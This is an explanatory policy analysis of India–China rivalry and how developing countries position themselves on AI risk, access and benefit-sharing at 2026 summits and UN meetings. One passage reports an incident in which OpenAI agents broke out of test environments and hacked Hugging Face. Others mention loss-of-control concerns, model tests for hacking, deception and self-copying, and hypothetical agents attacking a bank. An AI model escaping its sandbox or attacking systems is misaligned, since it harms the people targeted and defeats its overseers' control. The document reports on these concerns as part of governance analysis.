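# Whether India–China Rivalry Divides the Global South on AI Risk Governance

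## What are the two claims about India, China and the Global South?

India and China both claim to speak for the developing world, and in 2026 each extended that claim to AI governance. In February, India held an AI summit in New Delhi and produced a voluntary text, the AI Impact Declaration. By June, 91 countries had adopted it, according to *India emerges as key player in global AI ecosystem* (IANS, 2026). In July, China founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It had 38 members a month later, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

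Observers draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between India and China. The division claim is that it keeps developing countries from taking a common position on the risks of AI, because the two largest pull the others towards different diplomatic texts and groupings. The leverage claim is that it benefits these countries, because a small state courted by both can ask more of each.

### The groups and the issues

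"Global South" is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political grouping rather than a strictly geographical one. Down To Earth's *Rebuilding solidarity 'BRICS by BRICS'* bases this grouping on shared histories of colonialism, underdevelopment and unequal power. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) calls the Global South "an amorphous concept" and says that advocating its interests involves little beyond vague calls for a fairer distribution of power. This matters for the division claim because, if developing countries never shared a view on AI risk, their lack of a joint one can be explained without the rivalry.

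Two organisations give the idea of a Global South a formal structure. The Group of 77 (G77), which has over 130 members including India, is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the United Nations. China works alongside it, so the group issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". BRICS is much smaller. It is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and since 2024 it has added states such as Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Indonesia. It adopts declarations by consensus, so India and China can each block one. Chatham House counts 11 members and reports that the founders still disagree about the group's purpose, with Brazil and India treating it mainly as an economic forum and China and Russia mainly as a geopolitical one.

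Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI safety means measures against severe harm from them, such as testing before release, independent evaluation, limits on access or slower development. For example, before a developer may release a new model, a government laboratory could check whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Even India gets some of its compute through foreign partnerships. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a deal that the UAE and India signed in February 2026 for a supercomputer in India. The UAE pays, the chips are American, and Indian rules govern the data. The machine will run at 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations a second.

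Benefit-sharing means passing money, technology, model access or skills from the countries that lead in AI to those that do not. China's president, Xi Jinping, made such an offer at the BRICS summit in September 2026. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* describes a proposed open-source community for cooperation on large language models and their applications, with technical training.

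A sponsor can give one country a data centre or training and withhold them from its neighbour, but nobody can selectively provide protection from a dangerous model that is available everywhere.

### Division and leverage

The claim that the rivalry divides the Global South comes from writing about BRICS. TRENDS Group's *Rivalry Within Unity* bases it mostly on disputes over enlargement and money. China wanted BRICS to expand quickly, while India wanted slower expansion because it feared China would dominate a larger group. China backed big infrastructure loans through the group's New Development Bank, while India asked for more openness and equal representation in lending decisions. According to the paper, these disputes make it harder for BRICS to act quickly or take a common position, and if they get worse, smaller countries will have to choose a side. E-International Relations' *India-China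 Rivalry and its Long Shadow Over the BRICS*, written just after the group's October 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that India wants a better position in the existing order while China wants to build institutions outside it, so the group will mostly manage easy subjects such as climate change and public health.

The two accounts are not entirely consistent, though. TRENDS Group reports that China pushed for Iran and Ethiopia in the 2024 expansion, while India preferred states like the UAE. E-International Relations reports that India failed to get membership criteria adopted, but also that India had recommended every country admitted. In the second account, the rivals disagreed about pace and principle but then agreed on the list, which is much milder than paralysis. Neither text is about AI, so the division claim applies to AI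 only by analogy, and the analogy may not hold.

*Between the Tiger and the Dragon*, from India's World, states the leverage claim plainly. It argues that countries of the Global South "are not passive spectators" but use the competition between India and China for their own ends, and that the likely result is shifting, region-by-region coalitions with no single leader. Shahid and Sakib's *Sino-India Rivalry in South Asia* finds a common pattern of hedging in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka, all of which lie close to India and have seen China's influence grow. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, for example, Sri Lanka was still renegotiating its debts when it restarted the development of Colombo's port with India's Adani Group and agreed with the Chinese company Sinopec on an oil refinery next to the Chinese-operated port at Hambantota.

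A country that signs with both India and China has leverage only if one of them offered more because the other was there, and the agreements alone don't prove that. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) sees Global South countries gaining new choices on AI as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. But if a government gets better terms because Abu Dhabi is also bidding, India–China rivalry explains little of the improvement.

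### The rivalry since 2020

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never settled the dispute. In June 2020, soldiers from both armies died in a clash in the Galwan Valley. India's response included banning dozens of Chinese apps, among them TikTok and WeChat, and making it harder for Chinese companies to invest in key industries. The two countries kept trading, and their goods trade rose from $71 billion in the 2015–16 financial year to $128 billion in 2024–25, according to TRENDS Group. Most of the growth was in Chinese exports.

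A thaw began in October 2024, when the two governments agreed on border patrols and Xi met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in Kazan. Chatham House saw notable progress in border talks in August 2026, and that September Xi went to New Delhi, his first visit to India since 2019. E-International Relations had warned in 2024 against reading much into the border deal, arguing that Indian elites want several powers in Asia and believe China wants only one. The thaw allows a rough check on the division claim. If hostility splits developing countries, the splits should ease as relations improve. Yet India stayed out of WAICO in July 2026, well into the thaw, when four of the five founding BRICS members joined, as The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) pointed out. So the competition to lead may not depend on the border dispute.

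In that competition the two governments offer different things. *Who can lead the global south?*, by Upamanyu Basu and Neeraj Singh Manhas in The Round Table, describes India as a self-declared bridge between North and South that gathers about a hundred developing countries at its Voice of Global South Summit. It describes China as a power that leads through spending, with infrastructure projects in more than 140 countries. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, describes India's approach more critically. It says that in the International Solar Alliance, India provides the headquarters and the political leadership while others share the cost and China makes most of the hardware. The newspaper represents a rival government, but its description is not unreasonable.

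A similar division of labour has appeared in AI. India casts itself as "a moral voice" for countries without the means to cope with the technology, according to the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026). DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes China as particularly effective in UN processes, with a message about capacity-building, development and sovereignty that has support in both BRICS and the G77.

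### How unequal the two are in AI

China is a much stronger AI power than India, and the United States is far ahead of both in compute and money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. India shares the remaining 18% or so with every other country. Compute for training frontier models is even more concentrated. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute.

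Model output tracks the supply of chips. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. Quartz gives 50 and 30, which is nearly the same ratio. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Rhodium Group's study of India's data centre boom, says the country's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls".

Spending is harder to compare. Quartz puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out large sums from state funds. India's main public programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 103 billion rupees (somewhat over $1 billion). Comparing a government budget with a year of private investment gives only a sense of scale. Investors also committed more than $300 billion to data centres in India within a year, but Rhodium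 Group expects those centres mainly to serve foreign cloud companies, because Indian users leave much of the existing domestic capacity idle even at subsidised rates. Rhodium also expects Chinese developers to want to rent data-centre capacity in India, and finds Chinese models attractive for India's sovereign AI projects, so the two rivals may become each other's customers.

Xavier's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* lists what India can offer other countries, including training for thousands of foreign officials, in AI among other subjects, and public digital systems for identity and payments that have attracted interest across the Global South. But Xavier doubts that India can lead on technology alone, even among developing countries. The limited range of India's offers is a problem for the leverage claim. A health ministry that wants its staff trained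 can compare Indian and Chinese offers, but a ministry that wants a frontier model may find that India doesn't offer one.

### What would count as evidence

Fragmentation here means that developing countries fail to hold a joint position. It can appear in four ways, and it is easy to read too much into each.

- Conflicting texts. The same group of countries signs documents that ask for incompatible things, say one that calls for international limits on frontier models and another that rejects them. Two declarations with different emphases do not conflict.
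- Exclusive memberships, where a sponsor demands that a state which joins its grouping stay out of a rival one. India's absence from WAICO is India's own choice. It does not tell us whether Ethiopia, a member, may also work with India.
- Split votes, above all recorded votes at the United Nations in which some developing countries follow India and others follow China.
- The absence of joint proposals. This is the slipperiest, because countries fail to propose things all the time. It counts for most where a negotiation was open, the G77 or BRICS tried to draft something, and the draft died.

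Any of these signs would show that the Global South is divided, but the cause may not be India–China rivalry. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 and could not agree on a joint statement, so India issued one in its own name as chair. That is fragmentation, but *India's BRICS Challenge* (Raja Mohan, 2026) attributes it to the conflict in the Middle East. The United States is another possible cause. *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that India signed the declaration in November 2026. A split between friends of the United States and friends of China would exist without any Indian bid for leadership, and the obvious place to look for one is Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition.

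The division claim therefore needs evidence that the rivalry between India and China caused the division, such as a clause that one of them removed because the other wanted it, or a government that dropped a joint proposal after one of them pressured it. The claim is weaker if the same states freely join both sides' groupings, if India and China sign common texts with real commitments, or if developing countries disagree about AI risk for their own reasons.

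The best evidence for leverage is a state with an existing offer getting better terms, such as a lower price, more compute or fewer conditions, after a rival offer arrives. Delivery also matters, because promises at summits are easy to make. Standard packages that every country receives on the same terms would count against the claim, as would improvements that appear equally in places where only India or only China is active.

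Both claims could be true together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states could win access to safety test results from the leading AI companies, worth 3 to each state, but only if all five hold out together. China offers one of them a separate deal worth 1 if it drops the joint demand. The state will accept if it thinks the chance of the other four holding out is less than a third. If India then competes with China and the offer rises to 2, the state's terms have doubled, which fits the leverage claim. But the state now needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its partners to refuse, so the joint demand is more likely to collapse. If it does, the five together lose 15 while one of them gains 2.

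Most of the damage in this example comes from the condition attached to the deal. If the state could accept the compute and keep its name on the joint demand, it would not have to choose between them, and the bidding would not harm the group.

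## What do developing countries want on AI risk, and do they agree?

Developing countries nearly agree on access to AI. At UN meetings in Geneva and New York in 2026, and at a summit in Barbados, their governments kept asking for computing power, training and a part in writing the rules. They disagreed openly about whether anyone should restrain the most powerful models.

### The Geneva Dialogue

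The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers.

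In the six months before the meeting, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. This fits the usual picture of what developing countries want, but the governments included those of rich countries, so the result doesn't show what the Global South in particular wants. A government can also put capacity-building first for the sake of safety. For example, a health ministry that has nobody to test a medical chatbot must hire and train people before it can protect its patients.

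The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the discussions. According to CADE, the recurring themes were closing the AI gaps between countries, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. The co-chairs also recorded calls for more investment in computing power and data, and stressed that developing countries should be able to build and govern AI as well as use it. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it is not a negotiated position, and no delegation had to accept its wording or pay for anything in it. In Geneva, the South Centre, a policy research body that developing countries run jointly, asked for existing promises to come with financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

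Many of the participating governments were also new to the subject. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is about two-thirds of the delegations. The figure can hardly be literally true, since all UN members had a chance to discuss AI in 2024, when they agreed the Global Digital Compact that led to the Dialogue. But if it is even roughly right, many developing countries lack a joint position on frontier AI because they have not yet worked out their own positions.

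The Dialogue may not give them long to do so, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others thought the talks had stayed abstract.

### The speeches in New York

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders mentioned AI over the whole week, up from three in 2017.

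*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Several were about access. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned in almost the same words that the digital divide must not become a divide in AI. Bangladesh's Tarique Rahman asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology. Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Congo backed a proposed UN fund for capacity-building and tied AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned minerals, but he mainly demanded that Africa help write the rules on how companies and governments develop and use AI.

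Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made that demand for every country. She argued that AI will affect every state, so it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted those rules in a UN convention. A demand for a say in the rules is easy to support because it leaves open what they should contain, so governments that want strict testing and governments that want hardly any regulation can both make it.

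Leaders disagree when they talk about the risks themselves. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivered President Bola Tinubu's speech to the Assembly and said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He objected to starting from the risks. He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, then listed what it could do for health, schools, farming and government.

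Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and objected to governments controlling innovation at all, arguing that this gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He said Argentina would not regulate in advance and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. The meeting followed a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that humans must stay in control of how AI systems are built and must limit which capabilities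 they gain and how quickly, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Few of the other statements went as far on frontier safety. But Dar also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If a few countries set the pace and hold others back with restrictions, he said, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion.

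Speeches are limited evidence because they are not binding, and a leader who uses a speech's only paragraph on AI to ask for training may also favour testing. Jahangir and Hendrix also chose short, striking passages, which probably makes the governments look further apart than their full speeches would.

### How pacing could become gatekeeping

Dar's warning describes a real mechanism. A treaty could allow only licensed developers to train models above a certain size, and require a developer to have a large safety laboratory to get a licence. Today's leading companies would qualify, but a new company in Lahore or Lagos would not. Since the rule would slow everyone at the top equally, the leaders would keep their lead. If exporters enforced the treaty by refusing to sell large numbers of chips to countries without a licensed developer, universities and hospitals there would lose compute that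 they never meant to use for a frontier model.

A treaty limit that applied only to frontier training would take little from developing countries directly. Nearly all the compute for such training is in the United States and China, so hardly any developing country could train a frontier model soon, even without a treaty. They would also share in the protection if the limit prevented a catastrophe.

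The reply holds only if the limit stays confined to the most advanced models. Even a limit like that would affect poorer countries indirectly, because many users there rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models tend to follow the frontier after a delay, so slowing the frontier would also slow the supply of free models. Whether the limit is worth accepting depends on how large the risk is and what the countries that are behind get in return.

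It seems Pakistan could accept slower AI development if the terms protected access and all states settled them at the UN. Barbados wants something similar. Nigeria did not indicate in its speech what would make slower frontier development acceptable.

### Who signed the Call for Control

Two days before the Council met, leaders had a chance to put their names to something more specific. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want three groups to act:

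- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

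Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither India nor China was on the launch list.

Five of the signatories represent members of the G77: William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the UAE. Kazakhstan and Türkiye also signed. They are outside the G77, though some definitions of the Global South include them. The G77 has more than 130 members, so five is very few, and three of those five are rich countries.

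The launch list mostly shows whom the organisers reached in time, and the Call remained open for signature, so absence from the list does not imply opposition. Mottley, for example, was not on it, although she has asked for tougher measures than the Call contains.

The Call is also easier to accept than the argument about pacing might suggest. Its signatories do not ask anyone to slow down, and they say that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This partly answers Pakistan's objection. But they offer no compute or money, so a government that mainly wants access gains little from signing except a promise of help with evaluation.

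The two BRICS signatories, South Africa and the UAE, matter most for the claim that India–China rivalry divides the Global South. South Africa had joined China's WAICO two months before signing, and the UAE is paying for a supercomputer in India. Each cooperates closely with one of the rivals, yet both signed a text that neither India nor China had signed.

### The summit in Barbados

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked UN members there to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risk, with shared approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rules. He wanted them to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

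Mottley agreed, when asked, that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, giving her government the right to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. This could work for a model that runs on the company's servers, because the company can close the accounts. It would not stop people in Barbados from using a model they had already downloaded, or stop an agent attacking from abroad.

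Barbados would also struggle to get the clause. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could leave. If 100 countries asked for the same clause, the company would lose much more business by leaving. Small states need one another to win demands like this, so a split among them would do real harm.

Developing countries already disagree about who should pay for harm done by AI agents. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI companies to pay for what their agents do, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promised companies limited liability. If both governments follow through, a company could base its agents in Argentina, and a bank in Barbados harmed by them might struggle to recover its losses. This disagreement comes closer to a direct conflict between two policies than any other among developing countries in these months.

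The summit produced the same kind of agreement on access as Geneva. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charitable foundations set up regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country has a basic amount of computing power. In their closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, they urged more investment in the Global South. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, saw the summit as a response to the September Call. According to Xinhua, Mottley said participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

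Mottley also argued that a country need not choose between safety and access. She reasoned that a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report for China's state news agency. A paper that the UN's scientific panel on AI released the day before supports her argument with the example that AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Finding these failures requires testing the models in those languages, which a developer in California may never do.

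Her argument covers only some AI risks. Testing a chatbot in a local language protects the people who use it, but does little to stop a model from helping someone on another continent make a pathogen. Training people in Bridgetown will not give Barbados control over how a foreign company builds its next system. To limit that kind of risk, small states depend on rules that bind the countries where the companies are based.

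### Where agreement is strong and weak

The table sorts the positions from New York and Bridgetown by issue.

| Issue | What governments asked for | Differences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part in making the rules | Barbados wants it for every state, South Africa for Africa. Pakistan wants open talks at the UN, and Türkiye a UN convention. | Argentina opposes early rules, whoever writes them. | Strong on taking part, weaker on a treaty |
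| Compute access | Bangladesh wants affordable technology. The Congo raised AI infrastructure. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional chip pools. | Governments left open who would pay and which country would host the machines. | Strong in principle, untested in detail |
| Benefit-sharing | Bangladesh wants technology transfer and training. The Congo backs a UN fund. South Africa wants to process more of its minerals at home. | Nobody objected. | Strong |
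| Frontier safety | Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for mandatory testing. Pakistan wants human control over the speed of development. Barbados wants liability and a kill switch. | Nigeria rejects a focus on risk. Argentina promises not to regulate in advance and to limit liability. | Weak |

Developing countries agree strongly on compute and benefits because they are asking others to provide them. Bangladesh gives up nothing when the Congo asks for a training fund. This agreement could weaken once there is money to distribute, because a regional pool of chips has to be located in some country and a fund has to reject some applicants. Frontier safety is different from the start, since a government that accepts mandatory testing may have to impose it on companies it hopes to attract.

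### Regional bodies and civil society

The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) both had AI policies before the disputes of 2026. The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is largely a development plan for building skills, infrastructure and investment, and reducing risks is one of its five areas of work. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It gives organisations voluntary advice on matters such as assessing risks and deciding how closely a person should supervise a system.

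Neither document commits its members to a position on frontier models, and the members have not taken a common one. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, while Nigeria attacked what it saw as paranoia. Singapore was the only ASEAN country on the launch list. Neither India nor China belongs to these regional groups, so India–China rivalry is unlikely to be the only obstacle to a joint position on frontier safety.

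Campaigners make a stronger claim to speak for the South as a whole. Before the Geneva meeting, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for a "South-led AI paradigm". The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists their five demands: an end to what the coalitions call AI extractivism, action against corporate impunity, fairer governance of data, investment in public computing power for the world, and "common but differentiated responsibilities". The last phrase, from environmental diplomacy, means that all countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or are better able to solve it, should do more.

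The coalitions blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", which they say control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. They do not see China as an ally of the South. A campaigner who shares that view has no reason to care whether India or China leads.

The coalitions' agenda overlaps with governments' on compute, but much less elsewhere. Their five demands do not include frontier safety. South Africa and the Congo present their mineral deposits as a reason to give them a bigger role in AI, while the coalitions list minerals among what the South gives up, along with land, water and cheap labour.

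### What the disagreements follow

China's partners disagree about AI risk, so closeness to China does not decide a country's view of it. Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was a founding member of WAICO and, in the same speech, called for limits on the speed of AI. South Africa, also in WAICO, signed a call for mandatory testing. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, took nearly the opposite view at China's AI conference in Shanghai in July. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said, adding that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Enkhbayar no longer speaks for a government, so his remark deserves less weight than the others. Still, he reached much the same conclusion as Milei, whose country had joined the American-led Pax Silica in June.

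Membership of Pax Silica is an equally poor guide to a country's position on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues record that Kazakhstan and Argentina joined in the same month. In September the United States warned the Security Council against letting talks on AI "drift toward global governance". Argentina's speech fits that position, but Kazakhstan's president had just signed a text in favour of exploring an international institution for AI.

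There is less evidence of India's influence, because none of these countries follows India as clearly as Pakistan follows China. Bangladesh, which both rivals court, spoke about access and avoided the argument over frontier AI. It might have been wary of offending either of its large neighbours, or it might equally have said what a country with little compute would say regardless of the rivalry, since the Congo, which is much further from both, said almost the same.

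Income explains some of the demands for access. The UAE and Singapore can buy chips and hire engineers, so they gave up little by signing a text that offered neither. Bangladesh and the Congo asked for help with both technology and skills. But income does not predict views on frontier safety. In September, Kenya signed the Call, Nigeria rejected a focus on risk, Pakistan accepted pacing on conditions and Bangladesh did not take a side, though the World Bank puts all four in the same lower-middle-income group.

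Ambition in AI is no better at explaining which countries signed. The UAE signed even though it has invested heavily in its own models and its companies would have to submit to mandatory testing. Perhaps it thinks that testing will mostly burden American and Chinese companies, or that it will have more influence over the new institution's thresholds from inside than from outside.

A government's expectations of AI seem to matter more. Nigeria has over 200 million people and hopes for gains in farming, health and schools, so delay looks harmful. Barbados has a small economy, and a single successful attack could badly hurt its banks. It also has no influence over the companies whose AI agents might carry out such an attack. Both positions make sense without considering the rivalry between India and China.

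Domestic ideology explains Argentina's position, though one could easily mistake its cause for the influence of a bloc. BRICS invited Argentina to join in August 2023, before Javier Milei became president. He took office that December and declined the invitation within weeks. The same election brought in both his distrust of regulation and his preference for Washington. Even where a country's view on AI matches the groupings it belongs to, a change of government may have produced both.

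## Where do India and China disagree on AI risk, compute and benefits?

India and China disagree about how much control a state should have over AI, whose technology a country can trust, and whether an organisation in Shanghai should help write the rules. They describe their aims for AI in similar words. Both want every country to choose its own path and put development first, and neither supports slowing down frontier AI.

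### How each government set out its position

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, two of its principles prepared the ground for WAICO: respecting national sovereignty in the use of AI and developing AI as a global public good under the UN. China also used the Initiative to object to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a criticism plainly aimed at the United States.

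In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed WAICO. Basu (2026) points out in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that in that plan China accepted the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. A year later, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and Xi gave a speech there the next day.

India has no comparable series of international proposals. Its nearest thing to a doctrine is the AI Governance Guidelines, which the information technology ministry published in November 2025 for domestic use. One of the seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. The ministry also concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws on data, consumers and online content cover many of the harms. In Outlook Business' *Global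 South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, similarly defines responsible AI for a society like India's as home-grown tools, guidelines and "self-assessment protocols for innovators".

Jaishankar took this position to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." He meant that each country should develop its own models and decide how to use them. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

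The AI Impact Declaration is a less direct guide to India's views than Xi's speech is to China's. Xi did not have to negotiate his speech with anyone, whereas India had to find wording that dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, would accept. A gap in the declaration may therefore reflect another government's objection.

### Testing, binding rules and slower development

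Xi spoke about severe risks more directly than Jaishankar did. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted countries to keep improving their measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

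It is unclear how much he meant by it. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She doubts the speech proves that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry that a capable system might pursue aims nobody gave it. Xiaomeng Lu, another of the specialists, attributes the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to address other countries' fears.

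Jaishankar's warnings in New York were milder. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he warned of misuse that sharpens bias and weakens mutual respect, and said the technology had become a source of anxiety. But India has a longer record on frontier safety than the speech suggests. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, India and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, India, but not China, signed a ministerial statement agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier models.

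India's own summit produced a much weaker text. The participants recognised the importance of security, but their declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The wording was probably meant in part to win US support. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global AI governance altogether at the summit.

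At home, the two governments treat testing very differently. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. India tried something similar in March 2024, when its ministry told platforms to get permission before offering undertested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. China's compulsory checks would not necessarily catch a model that avoids forbidden political content but is good at designing pathogens. According to Lu, China still concentrates on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, expects stricter testing of capabilities to follow Xi's speech.

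Neither country has given a safety institute the power to stop the release of an AI model. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres that develops tests and advises the government. India has also funded related projects, including tools for detecting deepfakes, measuring bias and probing language models for security holes. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in February 2025 and links existing institutes so that they can deal with foreign ones together. One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tested leading models for skills such as hacking, deception and copying themselves. This research is closer to what frontier safety usually means than India's projects are, but developers need not act on the results.

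China is more ambitious than India about international rules, at least on paper. Xi wants a global framework based on consensus "at an early date". Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks WAICO could produce binding principles without a new treaty. But neither Xi's speech nor Magliveras's list of WAICO's functions includes outside inspections of Chinese laboratories. India relied on promises from companies. At the summit, large technology firms endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) describes these as voluntary agreements on transparency about how people use AI and on better coverage of neglected languages. Despite their name, the commitments do not limit dangerous capabilities.

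Neither India nor China asks anyone to slow AI development. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and India prefers innovation to restraint. Pakistan would accept slower development on certain conditions, but it cannot get support for this from either of the countries that claim to lead the South. Nothing in these texts supports Barbados's demand that AI companies pay for the damage their agents do.

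### What each government offers

China made the more specific promises. In a speech in Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional organisations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places average only seven or eight a year for each of about 130 developing countries. Xi did not promise chips or computing time in the speech, although he had told Chinese officials in April 2025 to work with the Global South on building and sharing computing power, according to MP-IDSA's *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*.

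One of the functions in WAICO's agreement is a platform that matches supply with demand among members. For example, a health ministry in Lesotho that wants software to read chest X-rays could post a request, and a company in Shenzhen could offer a product. That might save the ministry a long search, but none of the functions that Magliveras lists obliges the company to charge less than the market price or to train the ministry's staff.

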